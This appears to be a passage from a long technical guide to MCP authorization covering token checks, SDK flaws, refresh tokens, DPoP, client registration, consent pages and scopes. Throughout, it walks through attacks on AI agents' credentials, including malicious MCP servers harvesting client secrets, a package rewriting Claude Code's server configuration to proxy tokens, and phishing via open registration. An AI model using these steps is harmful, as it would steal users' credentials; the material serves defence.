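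In September 2026, the maintainers of the official Python software kit (SDK) for building MCP clients and servers disclosed that its client did not always check the login service that an MCP server named. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that a malicious server could name the attacker's own login service, or supply metadata that named the real one but gave the attacker's address for the token request. In either case, the client would send the attacker its authorization code, its PKCE verifier and its client secret, a kind of password that some applications use to identify themselves to the login service.

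In a test, Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, used the stolen values to get a valid token from a real login service. The code and verifier work only once, but the client secret stays valid until somebody changes it.

The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, and the maintainers fixed it in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. The fixed versions determine which login service to expect before fetching any metadata, and reject metadata that names a different one. The maintainers rated the severity at 6.5 out of 10 for the SDK's interactive login, where a person has to start the sign-in. They rated it 7.5 for `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider`, which log in as the application itself with no person present.

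Applications that use these two remain exposed after the update until their developer also sets `issuer=` to the address of the correct login service. The developer supplies their credentials, and a client ID or secret doesn't show which service issued it. Without the setting, the SDK can only rely on the MCP server to identify the login service, and an attacker may control that server. Version 1.30.0 produces a warning, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. An older component, `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider`, has no such setting, so developers have to replace it.

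Developers should also delete the client registrations that older versions stored, because those don't record which login service they belong to. The July revision requires clients to store credentials under the login service that issued them and never use them with another. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server before the update, its owner should replace the client secret and revoke the tokens.

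### What the MCP server must check

MCP doesn't prescribe a format for access tokens. Many authorization servers issue JSON Web Tokens, which are signed sets of fields. The fields in Ana's token might be:

```
{"iss": "https://login.example.com",
 "sub": "ana",
 "aud": "https://docs.example.com/mcp",
 "scope": "files:read",
 "exp": 1796472000}
```

The document server first verifies the signature with the authorization server's public key. If Ana changed `ana` to the finance director's name, the signature would no longer match. The server then checks that the token hasn't expired (`exp` counts the seconds since 1970, and here means noon UTC on 5 December 2026). The issuer must be one that the server trusts, since anybody can set up an authorization server and sign a token with Ana's name in it. The audience must be the document server.

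Other authorization servers issue opaque tokens, which are random strings with no readable content. The MCP server has to send each one to the authorization server's introspection endpoint, which returns the same kind of fields. GitLab describes a mistake in Google's MCP Toolbox, which checked the issuer only if the reply included the optional `iss` field. When the field was missing, the Toolbox could accept tokens from the wrong issuer. A server should treat a missing field as a failed check.

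The official TypeScript SDK had a similar gap in audience checking, which its maintainers disclosed on 20 October 2026 as CVE-2026-111771. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *MCP-SDK* that the SDK never checked whether a token was meant for the MCP server that received it. If a company's authorization server issued tokens for several services, the MCP server could accept a valid token for any of them. Ana's payroll token would have worked on the document server, and so would a token stolen from any poorly protected service in the company.

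The flaw affects versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 of the package `@modelcontextprotocol/sdk` and versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of `@modelcontextprotocol/server`. Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 add the check but leave it off by default. To switch it on, a developer has to make two changes:

- Pass the server's own address to `requireBearerAuth()` as `expectedResource`.
- Have `verifyAccessToken()`, the function in which the developer verifies tokens, return the token's audience as `AuthInfo.resource`.

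With only the first change, the server answers every request with a 401 error. This may be why the maintainers left the check off, since turning it on for everyone would have broken many working servers. A developer can therefore install the update, see that everything works, and still be running a server that violates a mandatory rule of the protocol.

Developers who can't update yet can have `verifyAccessToken()` reject any token whose audience doesn't include their server. Those who already did this were presumably not affected. Developers can test the check by obtaining a token for a different service from the same authorization server and sending it to the MCP server, which should return a 401.

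### Lifetime, renewal and revocation

Ana's token lasts an hour (`expires_in` is 3,600 seconds). MCP recommends short-lived access tokens but sets no maximum. An agent that works through the night would need several, and Ana can't log in every hour to get them. Tabata notes that agents may keep working long after the user's last interaction, which makes refresh tokens more important for them than for ordinary applications.

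A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that the client sends only to the authorization server, in exchange for a new access token:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=refresh_token
&refresh_token=<Ana's refresh token>
&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fclient.json
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fdocs.example.com%2Fmcp
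```

An eight-hour job with one-hour tokens needs seven of these renewals. If the authorization server's metadata lists the `offline_access` scope, the client may add it to its request to ask for a refresh token. The server doesn't have to issue one, so the client must be able to send Ana back to the login page.

A refresh token on Ana's laptop has some of the weaknesses of Ben's pasted key, because a thief can use it for longer than an hour. But it can only produce tokens with the permissions that Ana approved. For public clients, MCP also requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token at each renewal and disable the old one. A public client is one that can't keep a secret of its own, such as a desktop application that anybody can download and inspect.

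This replacement also helps detect theft. Suppose a thief copies Ana's refresh token and uses it before her assistant does. When the assistant presents its own copy, the server receives a disabled token. It can't determine which of the two is the thief, but under OAuth 2.1 it should revoke the current token as well, so both lose access and Ana has to log in again. While her assistant is switched off, it doesn't present the old token, so the thief can keep getting new ones.

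Revoking a refresh token may not end access immediately. Suppose Ana reports her laptop stolen at 10:30, and an administrator revokes her refresh token immediately. Her access token expires at 11:00. A server that verifies signed tokens locally cannot detect the revocation, so it accepts her access token for another 30 minutes. If the server checked the token with the introspection endpoint on every call, it would refuse her next call. However, each tool call would then need an extra request and would fail whenever the authorization server was down. A server could reasonably verify signatures for harmless reads and use introspection before payments or deletions.

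Progress' *Protected resource metadata and RFC 9728 compliance* shows an MCP server whose metadata lists addresses for token revocation and introspection. MCP's authorization rules don't require either, so an operator should check whether the login service offers them before relying on them.

### Stolen tokens and DPoP

The word `Bearer` in the header means that the token works for any program that has it. The document server can check that an authorization server issued the token to Ana's assistant for this server, but not that Ana's assistant is the program sending it.

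The German web host Mittwald offered an MCP server that let customers' assistants manage their hosting accounts. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, reports that an attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. A session token represents a completed login, so the attacker needed no passwords.

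Tokens could also leak from the client through another of the October flaws in the TypeScript SDK, CVE-2026-111769. If a server redirected the client to a different domain, the client could forward its custom headers there and, with some types of redirect, the request body too. Cornelißen notes that the body could contain a refresh token and a client secret. Updating the SDK is enough to fix this flaw, because the updated client follows redirects only within the same site.

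Another attack changes where the client connects. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stores its MCP servers' addresses in a configuration file. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* describes a demonstration in which a malicious software package rewrote those addresses when a developer installed it. Traffic then passed through the attacker's proxy, which could copy the OAuth tokens. Replacing the tokens may not help, since the package can rewrite the file again and the proxy can copy the new ones. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Mitiga reported this to Anthropic on 10 April 2026, and Anthropic replied two days later that the attack was out of scope because the user had already consented. An attacker who can run code on a developer's machine can do many other things, but the stolen tokens also work from other computers, even after the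 developer's machine has been cleaned.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is a standard way to stop a thief from using a stolen token. The IETF's *OAuth DPoP* (2023) contrasts it with bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use. The client generates a pair of keys and never sends out the private one. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. With each request, the client also sends a small proof signed with the private key, containing the time, the request's method and address, and a hash of the token. The server receiving the request checks that the proof's key matches the fingerprint. A thief with only the token can't produce a valid proof without the private key.

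DPoP would fit MCP imperfectly because its proof covers the method and address of a request but not its body. Since every MCP message is a POST to the same address, a proof sent with `read_document` would also be valid for `edit_document`. Somebody who captured a token and a fresh proof could use them to call a different tool, unless the server rejected proofs it had already received. DPoP also doesn't stop malware that can use the private key on Ana's laptop.

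DPoP is not part of the 2026-07-28 revision. A proposal to add it, SEP-1932, was in review in March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol. The project's later roadmap assigns DPoP to a working group on agent identity that was still forming. Server operators can already request DPoP through an optional field in the RFC 9728 metadata file, `dpop_bound_access_tokens_required`. Smith's *OAuth Authorization Server Metadata Parameter for Requiring DPoP* proposes adding the same field to authorization servers' metadata. Because MCP doesn't require clients to support DPoP, a server that required it would have to reject every client that sends only a bearer token.

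## How does the authorization server know which application is asking?

Ana's login identifies her to the authorization server. The server must also identify the program that will receive her token, because whoever controls that program can read her files until the token expires. A strong password doesn't help, because Ana could log in correctly at her company's real login page and still give a stranger access.

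An August 2025 blog post by Model Context Protocol explains that the authorization server needs the program's name to show on the consent page, where Ana approves or refuses the request, and a callback address, to which her browser delivers the authorization code. A malicious program could call itself Claude Desktop, and Ana might approve it because she uses the real Claude Desktop.

Client registration makes an application known to an authorization server before it asks for tokens. The application gets a client ID, which it sends with every login.

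### Clients and servers with no prior contact

The maker of a calendar app knows in advance that the app will use Google's calendar service, so they can register it with Google before releasing it. In MCP, the user often chooses the server by pasting its address into the client. The developer of Ana's assistant and the operator of the document server may never have heard of each other's software. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, argue that MCP has to handle this case well because its value comes from connecting arbitrary clients and servers.

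There are also too many servers to register every client by hand. *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025) puts the number of servers in the MCP registry at 2,000. If each had its own authorization server, 50 clients would need 100,000 registrations, and every new server would add 50 more.

### Three ways to register

For **registration in advance**, a developer fills in a form on the service's website and receives a client ID, often with a client secret. Google asks for a company name, a domain, contact details and links to a privacy policy, as the security blogger hi120ki notes in *Weaponize the MCP*. The developer then builds the client ID into the application. Alternatively, the user registers the application and types the client ID into its settings.

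**Dynamic registration.** The client registers itself when it first meets an authorization server, using a standard called RFC 7591. Ana's assistant would send its own description:

```
POST /register HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Content-Type: application/json

{"client_name": "Example Assistant",
 "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"],
 "application_type": "native",
 "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"}
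```

The authorization server stores the description and returns a new client ID, such as `c81f40`. Nobody reviews the request, and with open registration the client can send it without logging in.

**Client ID Metadata Documents.** The developer publishes the description once, at a web address that also serves as the client ID. The file for Ana's assistant is at `https://assistant.example/client.json`:

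```
{"client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
 "client_name": "Example Assistant",
 "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"],
 "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
 "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"}
```

The login then works as follows:

1. The assistant looks for `client_id_metadata_document_supported` in the authorization server's metadata.
2. It opens Ana's browser at the login page, with the file's address as its client ID.
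3. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the `client_id` inside matches the address exactly.
4. It checks that the file lists the callback address in the login request.
5. It shows Ana the consent page, and the login continues as usual.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets out an order of preference for clients that support all three methods. If none is available, the client should ask the user to enter the registration details.

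| Method | Who describes the client | Status in the July 2026 revision | Order of preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration in advance | The developer or user, by hand | Recommended for clients | First, if the client already has an ID |
| Client ID Metadata Document | The developer, in a published file | Recommended for clients and authorization servers | Second |
| Dynamic registration | The client, automatically | Optional and deprecated | Third |

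The protocol recommended dynamic registration in June 2025, made it optional that November when it adopted metadata documents, and deprecated it in July 2026. New software should not use it, but it remains part of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows its removal no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

### How an attacker uses open registration

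Suppose `login.example.com` accepts dynamic registration from anyone. An attacker sends the same request as Ana's assistant, with the same name, but gives `https://evil.example/callback` as the callback address. The attack then needs only a link:

1. The authorization server returns a genuine client ID for the attacker's registration.
2. The attacker generates a PKCE verifier and challenge, and builds a link to the company's real login page.
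3. Ana receives the link in a message that says her assistant needs to reconnect to the document server.
4. She logs in on the real page, sees a request from "Example Assistant" and approves it.
5. Her browser delivers the authorization code to `evil.example`, and the attacker exchanges it for a token to her files.

Checking the domain before logging in doesn't help Ana, because the domain is correct. hi120ki points out that passkeys, which work only on the real website, don't stop the attack either. PKCE doesn't stop it because the attacker has the right verifier. Checking `state` and `iss` doesn't help because the client does the checking, and the attacker is the client.

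If the operator disables the malicious registration, the attacker can create another within seconds. The operator also has little chance of tracing the attacker, who never had to give a company name or a contact address.

Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* recommends restricting the callback addresses that clients may register. The authorization server could accept `localhost`, address types that open a particular desktop application, such as `cursor://`, and a list of approved websites. This stops the attack above, but the operator must approve each new web-based client and check existing registrations. The payments company Square introduced such a restriction after researchers reported a flaw in its MCP server, but applied it only to new registrations, so clients registered earlier could still exploit it.

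hi120ki suggests limiting the scopes available to dynamically registered clients, so that a successful attack at least can't change a password or transfer money.

An even simpler flaw is that some authorization servers accept a client ID without checking that anybody registered it, so an attacker can claim the ID of a familiar application. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "blind client trust" in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They found at least one flaw in dynamic registration on nearly every server they tested.

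### What a metadata document proves

With metadata documents, the attacker can no longer use the assistant's identity with a different callback address. If the attacker claims to be `https://assistant.example/client.json`, the authorization server fetches that file, doesn't find `evil.example` among the callbacks, and refuses the request. To add `evil.example` to the file, the attacker would have to take over the developer's website.

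The attacker can still publish a file at `https://evil.example/client.json` containing the name "Example Assistant" and a copied logo. The file would pass every technical check, because a metadata document proves only that the client's description came from a particular web address. Parecki and Smith (2026) warn in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, the current draft of the IETF standard, that a client can use the name and logo it supplies to impersonate a better-known application.

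Knowing the domain still lets an authorization server accept only certain domains, or show an extra warning for a domain registered last week. Parecki and Smith give the example of an extra warning for the first 100 users who authorize a new client. A company can also review a client manually and register its document address in advance, and the client can use the same ID elsewhere.

However, if the assistant's developer lets `assistant.example` expire, the next owner can publish a new file at the same address and take over the client's identity. The draft lets authorization servers decide whether to ask users for consent again when a client's callback addresses or keys change.

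### Impersonation on the user's own computer

Desktop applications usually receive the authorization code at a `localhost` address, which refers to the user's own computer. Any program running there can listen at such an address. Carleton and Parecki describe how a malicious program on Ana's laptop could use this:

1. It starts a login with the real assistant's document address as its client ID.
2. It listens at `http://localhost:3000/callback`, the address in the real assistant's file.
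3. Ana approves the request, and her browser delivers the code to the malicious program.

The authorization server receives the correct client ID and a callback address that matches the file, so it can't detect the impersonation. The malicious program has its own PKCE verifier, so it can complete the exchange. It may not need port 3000, because the OAuth rules let desktop applications use a different port for each login.

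This attack is harder than sending a link, since Ana has to run the malicious program. Such a program could already do a lot of damage on her laptop, but the token would also give the attacker access to files that exist only on the document server, possibly from another computer and after she has removed the program. Dynamic registration has the same weakness, and so does registration in advance for a desktop application that can't keep a secret.

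A web-based client can identify itself more reliably because it can keep a private key on its own server and publish the matching public key in its metadata document. The authorization server then requires a signature made with the private key before it issues a token. The metadata document can't contain a shared secret because anybody can read it.

The developer of a desktop application could run a similar signing service. Ana would log in to the service, which would give her assistant a short-lived signed statement to send to the authorization server. Carleton and Parecki concede that a malicious program could still relay its requests through that service. They say that having the operating system confirm the application's identity is a stronger defence, but not every platform offers this.

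### Fetching an address from a stranger

An authorization server that supports metadata documents has to fetch a web address chosen by an unknown client. Suppose the company's authorization server can reach an internal administration page at `https://10.0.0.8/restart`. An attacker could submit that address as a client ID and make the server send the request from inside the company's network. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

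Carleton and Parecki recommend that the authorization server wait until the user has logged in, then check which network address the name resolves to before fetching anything. They think attackers are unlikely to use many authorization servers to flood a website with requests, because each fetch takes about as much traffic to trigger as it produces and the servers can store the results.

The IETF's rules on fetching have become stricter. The first working-group draft (Parecki and Smith, 2025) says authorization servers should avoid fetching from private and local addresses. The November 2026 version forbids this in production and also forbids following redirects automatically, since a harmless-looking address could redirect to an internal one. Both versions recommend reading no more than 5 kilobytes.

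MCP's July 2026 revision refers to the first draft, so an authorization server can comply with MCP while following that draft's weaker rules. Developers should follow the newer draft, which also requires the authorization server to include `iss` in its response. MCP so far only recommends including it.

### What the consent page can and cannot do

The authorization server can't determine whether Ana meant to connect a particular application, so it has to ask her on a consent page. The Model Context Protocol requires this page to display the host name of the callback address clearly, and recommends an extra warning if the client uses only `localhost` callbacks. Parecki and Smith recommend also showing the host name of the client ID. They don't require the page to show the client's name or logo, and suggest that an authorization server could reserve these for clients that somebody has reviewed.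 If the server shows a logo, it must serve its own checked copy so the client can't swap the image later.

Here is what such a page would show Ana in four situations:

| Who starts the login | Name | Host of the client ID | Host of the callback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her real assistant | Example Assistant | `assistant.example` | `localhost` |
| An attacker who used dynamic registration | Example Assistant | None | `evil.example` |
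| An attacker with a metadata document | Example Assistant | `evil.example` | `evil.example` |
| A malicious program on her laptop | Example Assistant | `assistant.example` | `localhost` |

The name is the same in every row, so a page that shows only the name gives Ana no protection. She can spot both remote attackers by their host names if she reads them and remembers which domain her assistant uses. But nothing on the page distinguishes the malicious program on her laptop from her real assistant.

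Many consent pages give users less information. Obsidian Security found MCP servers whose consent prompts left out important details such as the client's name or callback address, and warns that users then approve requests blindly. Zhou and colleagues also found servers that didn't display the callback address. Some servers that pass the login on to another service can skip that service's consent page.

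Ana may not read even a complete page carefully, because she has just logged in at a site she trusts and wants to get on with her work. hi120ki notes that most MCP callbacks go to `localhost`, so the recommended warning would appear in most legitimate logins, and users will probably learn to ignore it. An easier rule for Ana is to approve only logins she has just started herself in her assistant. That would protect her from a link in a message, whatever the page displays.

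### Credentials tied to one authorization server

If the document server's operator moves from `login.example.com` to a different login service, the assistant finds the new one in the server's metadata file. If the assistant sent its old client ID and secret to the new service, a malicious MCP server could collect clients' secrets by announcing a move to an attacker's login service.

This is why Model Context Protocol ties registered credentials to the authorization server that issued them. What happens after a move depends on how the client registered:

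- With dynamic registration, the client must register again.
- With registration in advance, it should show an error, because somebody has to register it with the new service by hand.
- With a metadata document, it can keep using the same client ID, which any authorization server can look up.

The binding rule works only if the client also checks which authorization server it is dealing with, and the official Python SDK did not always do this. Duende Software (2026), which makes software for running authorization servers, treats the rule as guidance for clients that requires no changes from its own customers. The operator of an honest authorization server cannot see that a client has sent its secret somewhere else.

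The July revision also requires clients to declare an `application_type` during dynamic registration. Desktop, mobile and command-line applications should declare `native`, and applications hosted on a remote website should declare `web`. Authorization servers that follow OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, assume `web` if the field is missing. They may then reject a `localhost` callback, which would prevent Ana's assistant from registering.

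Duende Software recommends using the type a client declares to check its callback address more precisely. This mostly keeps honest clients from failing. It does little to stop attackers, because they can declare whichever type suits their callback.

### The case for the change and the objections

Aaron Parecki co-wrote both the IETF draft and the proposal to add metadata documents to MCP, and works on identity standards at Okta, a company that sells login services. His main objection to dynamic registration, in a November 2025 post, is the daily work of running it. The authorization server must offer a public address where strangers can add entries to its database. Entries only accumulate, since the same application on two of Ana's computers normally registers twice. An operator who deletes old entries has no clear definition of "old" and no way to notify the clients, whose users then often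 can't log in and don't know why. To avoid this, some clients register again at every login, which makes the database grow even faster.

With a metadata document, an application has one ID everywhere, and the authorization server can fetch the application's description when needed. Parecki notes that IndieAuth, a login system for personal websites, has worked this way for over a decade.

Willison (2025) quotes the software engineer Kenton Varda, who said that almost nobody had implemented the dynamic registration standard, RFC 7591, before MCP. Varda thought it may be among MCP's most important contributions, because agents don't know in advance which servers they will use. Metadata documents meet the same need, so his reasoning supports automatic registration more than RFC 7591 in particular.

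Parad (2025), in *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, raised a different problem on the IETF's OAuth mailing list. Anyone who can register a callback address can build a link that starts at a trusted login site and ends at a malicious page. The authorization server may redirect the user there if the request contains a deliberate error, or even after the user refuses consent. Parad doubted that metadata documents would help. Parecki replied that an authorization server should never redirect automatically to an address it doesn't trust, and that a metadata document gives the server a domain to base that decision on. Parad agreed that requiring some action from the user greatly reduces the harm, but doubted that many providers were thinking about the problem.

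On the same list, Neil wrote that the proposal "sounds like a security nightmare" but supported adopting it, because he saw the need for it and thought the problems could be solved. He wanted the document to be a signed statement, which would let a third party vouch for a client. The current draft allows such statements but doesn't require them. Carleton and Parecki had considered using signed statements with dynamic registration but rejected the idea as more complex.

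Metadata documents also create work for small developers, because anyone who writes a desktop client needs a stable web address for as long as people use the program. Carleton and Parecki considered this a small burden, since most clients already have a website. They worried more that another registration method would make MCP's login rules harder to implement, and wrote that the protocol should adopt their method only if it was clearly better.

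In tests that Obsidian Security published after the November 2025 revision, only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers supported metadata documents. Outside MCP, only 27 of 660 authorization server addresses supported dynamic registration, so many companies had put an MCP server with its own registration system in front of their existing login service. Obsidian Security expects metadata documents to make many of these intermediate servers unnecessary, because a company could add support for the documents to the login service it already runs.

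## How narrow can a token's permissions be made?

A scope is a short text label, and each service defines its own. The document server's developer defines `files:read` and decides which tools it covers, while another developer might name the same permission `documents.view`. The client copies the labels into its login request, separated by spaces. The authorization server may grant fewer scopes than requested, for example because Ana refuses one, and its reply lists those it granted. The MCP server then has to check on every call that the token's scopes cover the tool.

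### Which scopes the client requests first

A general-purpose assistant can't tell which of an unfamiliar server's scopes it will need. Model Context Protocol therefore gives the client a fixed order:

1. If the server's 401 reply names scopes, request those.
2. Otherwise, request everything under `scopes_supported` in the server's metadata file. If the file has no such list, leave the `scope` field out.

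The protocol intends `scopes_supported` to list only the scopes that basic use requires, though the name suggests a full catalogue. If a developer includes `files:delete`, every client that falls back on the list will request permission to delete files. According to the protocol's security guidance, this fallback follows least privilege because the authorization server and the user can settle the right permissions at the consent page. That is hard to accept unless the list is short, especially since users decline pages with too many scopes, according to the same guidance. A server developer can avoid the problem by naming scopes in every 401 reply and still keeping the list short.

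### Asking for more during a task

Ana's assistant holds a token with `files:read`. She asks it to correct a figure in the third-quarter budget, and the model chooses `edit_document`:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <token with files:read>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: edit_document

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 12, "method": "tools/call",
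 "params": {"name": "edit_document",
            "arguments": {"path": "finance/q3-budget.xlsx",
                          "cell": "C14", "value": "48200"}}}
```

The server refuses the call and names the missing scope:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://docs.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  error="insufficient_scope",
  error_description="Editing a document needs files:write",
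  scope="files:write"
```

If the edit needed two further scopes, the server should name both at once, so that Ana doesn't have to go through two consent pages. The client adds `files:write` to the scopes it requested before and opens the login page again. Apart from a fresh PKCE challenge and `state`, only one line of the address differs from her first login:

```
  &scope=files%3Aread%20files%3Awrite
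```

Ana sees that the assistant now wants to change files, and approves. The client exchanges the new code and receives a new token:

```
{"access_token": "<Ana's new access token>",
 "token_type": "Bearer",
 "expires_in": 3600,
 "scope": "files:read files:write"}
```

It then resends the edit with this token, and the server carries it out. This procedure is called step-up authorization and was added to the protocol in November 2025.

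The client should retry only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent, because a new scope can't fix every refusal. Ana may read 40 files but edit only 12 of them, and no scope can extend her own permissions. If the server returned `insufficient_scope` when she tried to edit one of the other 28, the client would show her a consent page, but approving it wouldn't allow the edit. Servers should return that error only for calls that another scope would allow.

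A step-up also doesn't prove that Ana herself approved the request. If her browser is still logged in, anybody using her unlocked laptop could approve it. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that MCP has not adopted RFC 9470, a separate standard that lets a service demand a recent or stronger login.

Some clients have handled step-up poorly. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user's bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a client that displayed the error but let the user approve the extra scope only by logging out and starting again. In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that OpenAI's instructions for building apps differed from the protocol's. Both are individual reports, and the companies may have changed their software since.

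### Permissions that only grow

The client requests the old scopes together with the new one because a new token normally replaces the old one. Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, describes what happened without this rule. His company, WunderGraph, makes software that combines several data services behind one interface. He connected the example client from the official TypeScript SDK to a test server with one tool for reading employee records and another for changing them:

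1. The client held `employees:read` and called the tool that makes changes.
2. The server refused and named `employees:write`.
3. The client requested only `employees:write`, so its new token could no longer read.
4. The next read failed, and the client requested only `employees:read`.

The browser kept opening for another login, which servers were supposed to prevent under the previous revision of the MCP specification by repeating the client's existing scopes in each refusal. Clients were also supposed to treat the named scopes as "authoritative for satisfying the current request", which a developer could read as the complete set to request. Soormally argued that a server should name only the scopes the operation needs and that the client should keep track of the rest. The July 2026 revision follows this approach, as does the draft of the next revision. The Ruby SDK adopted it in June.

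Tabata connects the rule to long-running agent work, where a task may come to need further privileges. But nothing in the procedure removes a scope. Suppose Ana's assistant reads files on Monday, edits one on Tuesday and shares one on Wednesday. On Friday it only needs to read, but its token still allows all three, as would a stolen copy. Refreshing the token doesn't normally help, because the new access token has the same scopes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes the same problem in servers' own permissions, where servers request more scopes as they gain features and keep them all when they drop features.

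The protocol's wording can make the growth worse. Under one passage, clients should keep the scopes they were previously *granted*, and under another, the scopes they previously *requested*. If a client follows the second passage, every later request would include any scope that Ana has already refused. Clients should remember which scopes she refused and leave them out until she asks for something that needs them.

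For a single task on a service like Google's, requesting permissions step by step adds very little excess permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) tested this on 23,448 artificial workflows built from Google's published permission tables. A program that took the narrowest sufficient permission at each step ended with the smallest set for the whole workflow in 98.8–99.5% of cases. Even a program that deliberately took the widest of the minimal options exceeded that set in only 5.5% of cases. The excess comes from keeping permissions after the task that needed them.

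A client has several ways to limit this, since the union is a recommendation and not a requirement:

- It can keep two tokens, one with `files:read` and one with `files:write`, and send the second only with edits. A token that leaks from a read request then can't change anything. If a thief copies the assistant's whole credential store, the separation achieves nothing.
- It can request fewer scopes at renewal, which OAuth allows. The access token becomes narrower, but the refresh token keeps the full set.
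- It can obtain write access for ten minutes without a refresh token. Ana would have to approve again for a later edit. A short lifetime doesn't narrow anything if the client can renew the same permissions automatically.
- It can discard its tokens when a task ends, at the cost of a new consent page for the next one.

Two tokens seem the best default for an assistant that mostly reads. An operator can also handle writes in a separate job. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of GitHub's agentic workflows, which run the MCP server read-only and send changes through a job with its own permissions.

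### Scopes for a server with six tools

Suppose the document server offers `list_folder`, `search_documents`, `read_document`, `edit_document`, `share_document` and `delete_document`. Its developer could define a single scope for everything, separate scopes for reading and writing, or a scope for each tool. The developer could also define one scope for the three reading tools and a separate scope for each of the other three.

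Ana has two jobs for the assistant. For a summary, it searches and reads. For a correction, it searches, reads, edits and then shares the result. The table is based on the assumptions that each job starts with a new login, that the first login covers only what the search needs, and that the server lists only the missing scopes.

| Scopes | Consent pages, summary | Consent pages, correction | Tools a thief could use after the summary | After the correction |
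| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for everything | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Read and write | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| One per tool | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Read, edit, share, delete | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Giving each reading tool its own scope adds almost no protection, even though one scope per tool limits a stolen token to the fewest tools. A thief who can search and read can reach the same 40 files as one who can also list folders, and Ana has to go through an extra consent page. The read and write design has a different weakness, because permission to correct one number also lets a thief delete or share files. Sharing particularly needs its own scope, since an outsider given access to a file may keep that access after the token expires. The fourth design therefore fits this server best. Two scopes would be enough for a server whose only writing tool adds comments.

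People stop reading consent pages when they see too many. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, questioned 16 people who use AI agents about the prompts that ask whether a tool may run. Only three read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. The sample is small and the prompts were not OAuth consent pages, but OAuth pages are longer, so people are probably no more likely to read them carefully.

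A server can reduce the number of prompts by naming related scopes in the same challenge. The protocol's guidance recommends including scopes that commonly work together and permits ones the client may need soon, but it lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts as a mistake. On the document server, a challenge for `edit_document` might reasonably include the sharing scope if most users share what they edit, but it should never include the deletion scope.

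Larger products may need several layers of scopes. In WunderGraph's design, as Soormally describes it, a client needs one scope to connect, another to list tools, a third to call any tool, and a fourth for the particular tool. A server like this has to list all the missing scopes when it refuses a request, or the user could have to consent several times before the first useful call.

### When no scope is the narrowest

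Scopes often overlap. If `files:all` includes everything in `files:read`, the server must accept either for a read, and the narrower choice is obvious. Other pairs can't be ranked. Xu gives the example of reading a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two permissions are sufficient, and no smaller one exists:

| Permission | Operations it allows | Of which change something | Services it reaches |
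| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A company worried about damage would choose the second, and one worried about leaks might choose the first. Xu found at least two such minimal choices, neither narrower than the other, for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, depending on the type of login, and for 3.2% on Google. Xu generated the tasks from the way Microsoft and Google group their operations, so the figures describe the permission tables, not how often working agents face this choice.

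Minimal choices for the same task can differ greatly in how much they allow. For editing a message in Microsoft Teams, one allows 6 operations and another allows 265. Xu also offered six leading AI models a mixture of minimal and larger permissions and told them to choose the one that granted the least extra authority. The models chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but they chose the one with the fewest operations in only 74.1%.

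He recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. MCP doesn't support this, because the `scope` field in a refusal lists scopes to request and can't mark them as alternatives. The server's developer therefore chooses in advance for every user.

### One folder, 500 euros, until Friday

Ana might want her assistant to edit only the third-quarter folder. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope is tied to an operation, not to particular resources, so `files:write` can't limit the assistant to that folder. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 apps that use Google accounts and concluded that Google's scopes are too coarse, so apps have to fetch more data than they need and filter it themselves.

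A developer could put the folder in the scope name, as in `files:write:finance/q3`, which works for a handful of folders. But 500 folders and four kinds of permission would require 2,000 scopes, and the list would change whenever someone renamed a folder. Limits on amounts of money are harder to express this way because there are too many possible amounts to list. Time limits are easier because tokens expire, but the expiry applies to every permission in the token, and a refresh token can extend access beyond it.

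*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, or RFC 9396, is a standard that Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023) wrote for such cases. It adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which contains structured data instead of labels. Ana's assistant might send:

```
[{"type": "document_access",
  "locations": ["https://docs.example.com/mcp"],
  "actions": ["read", "edit"],
  "folder": "finance/q3"}]
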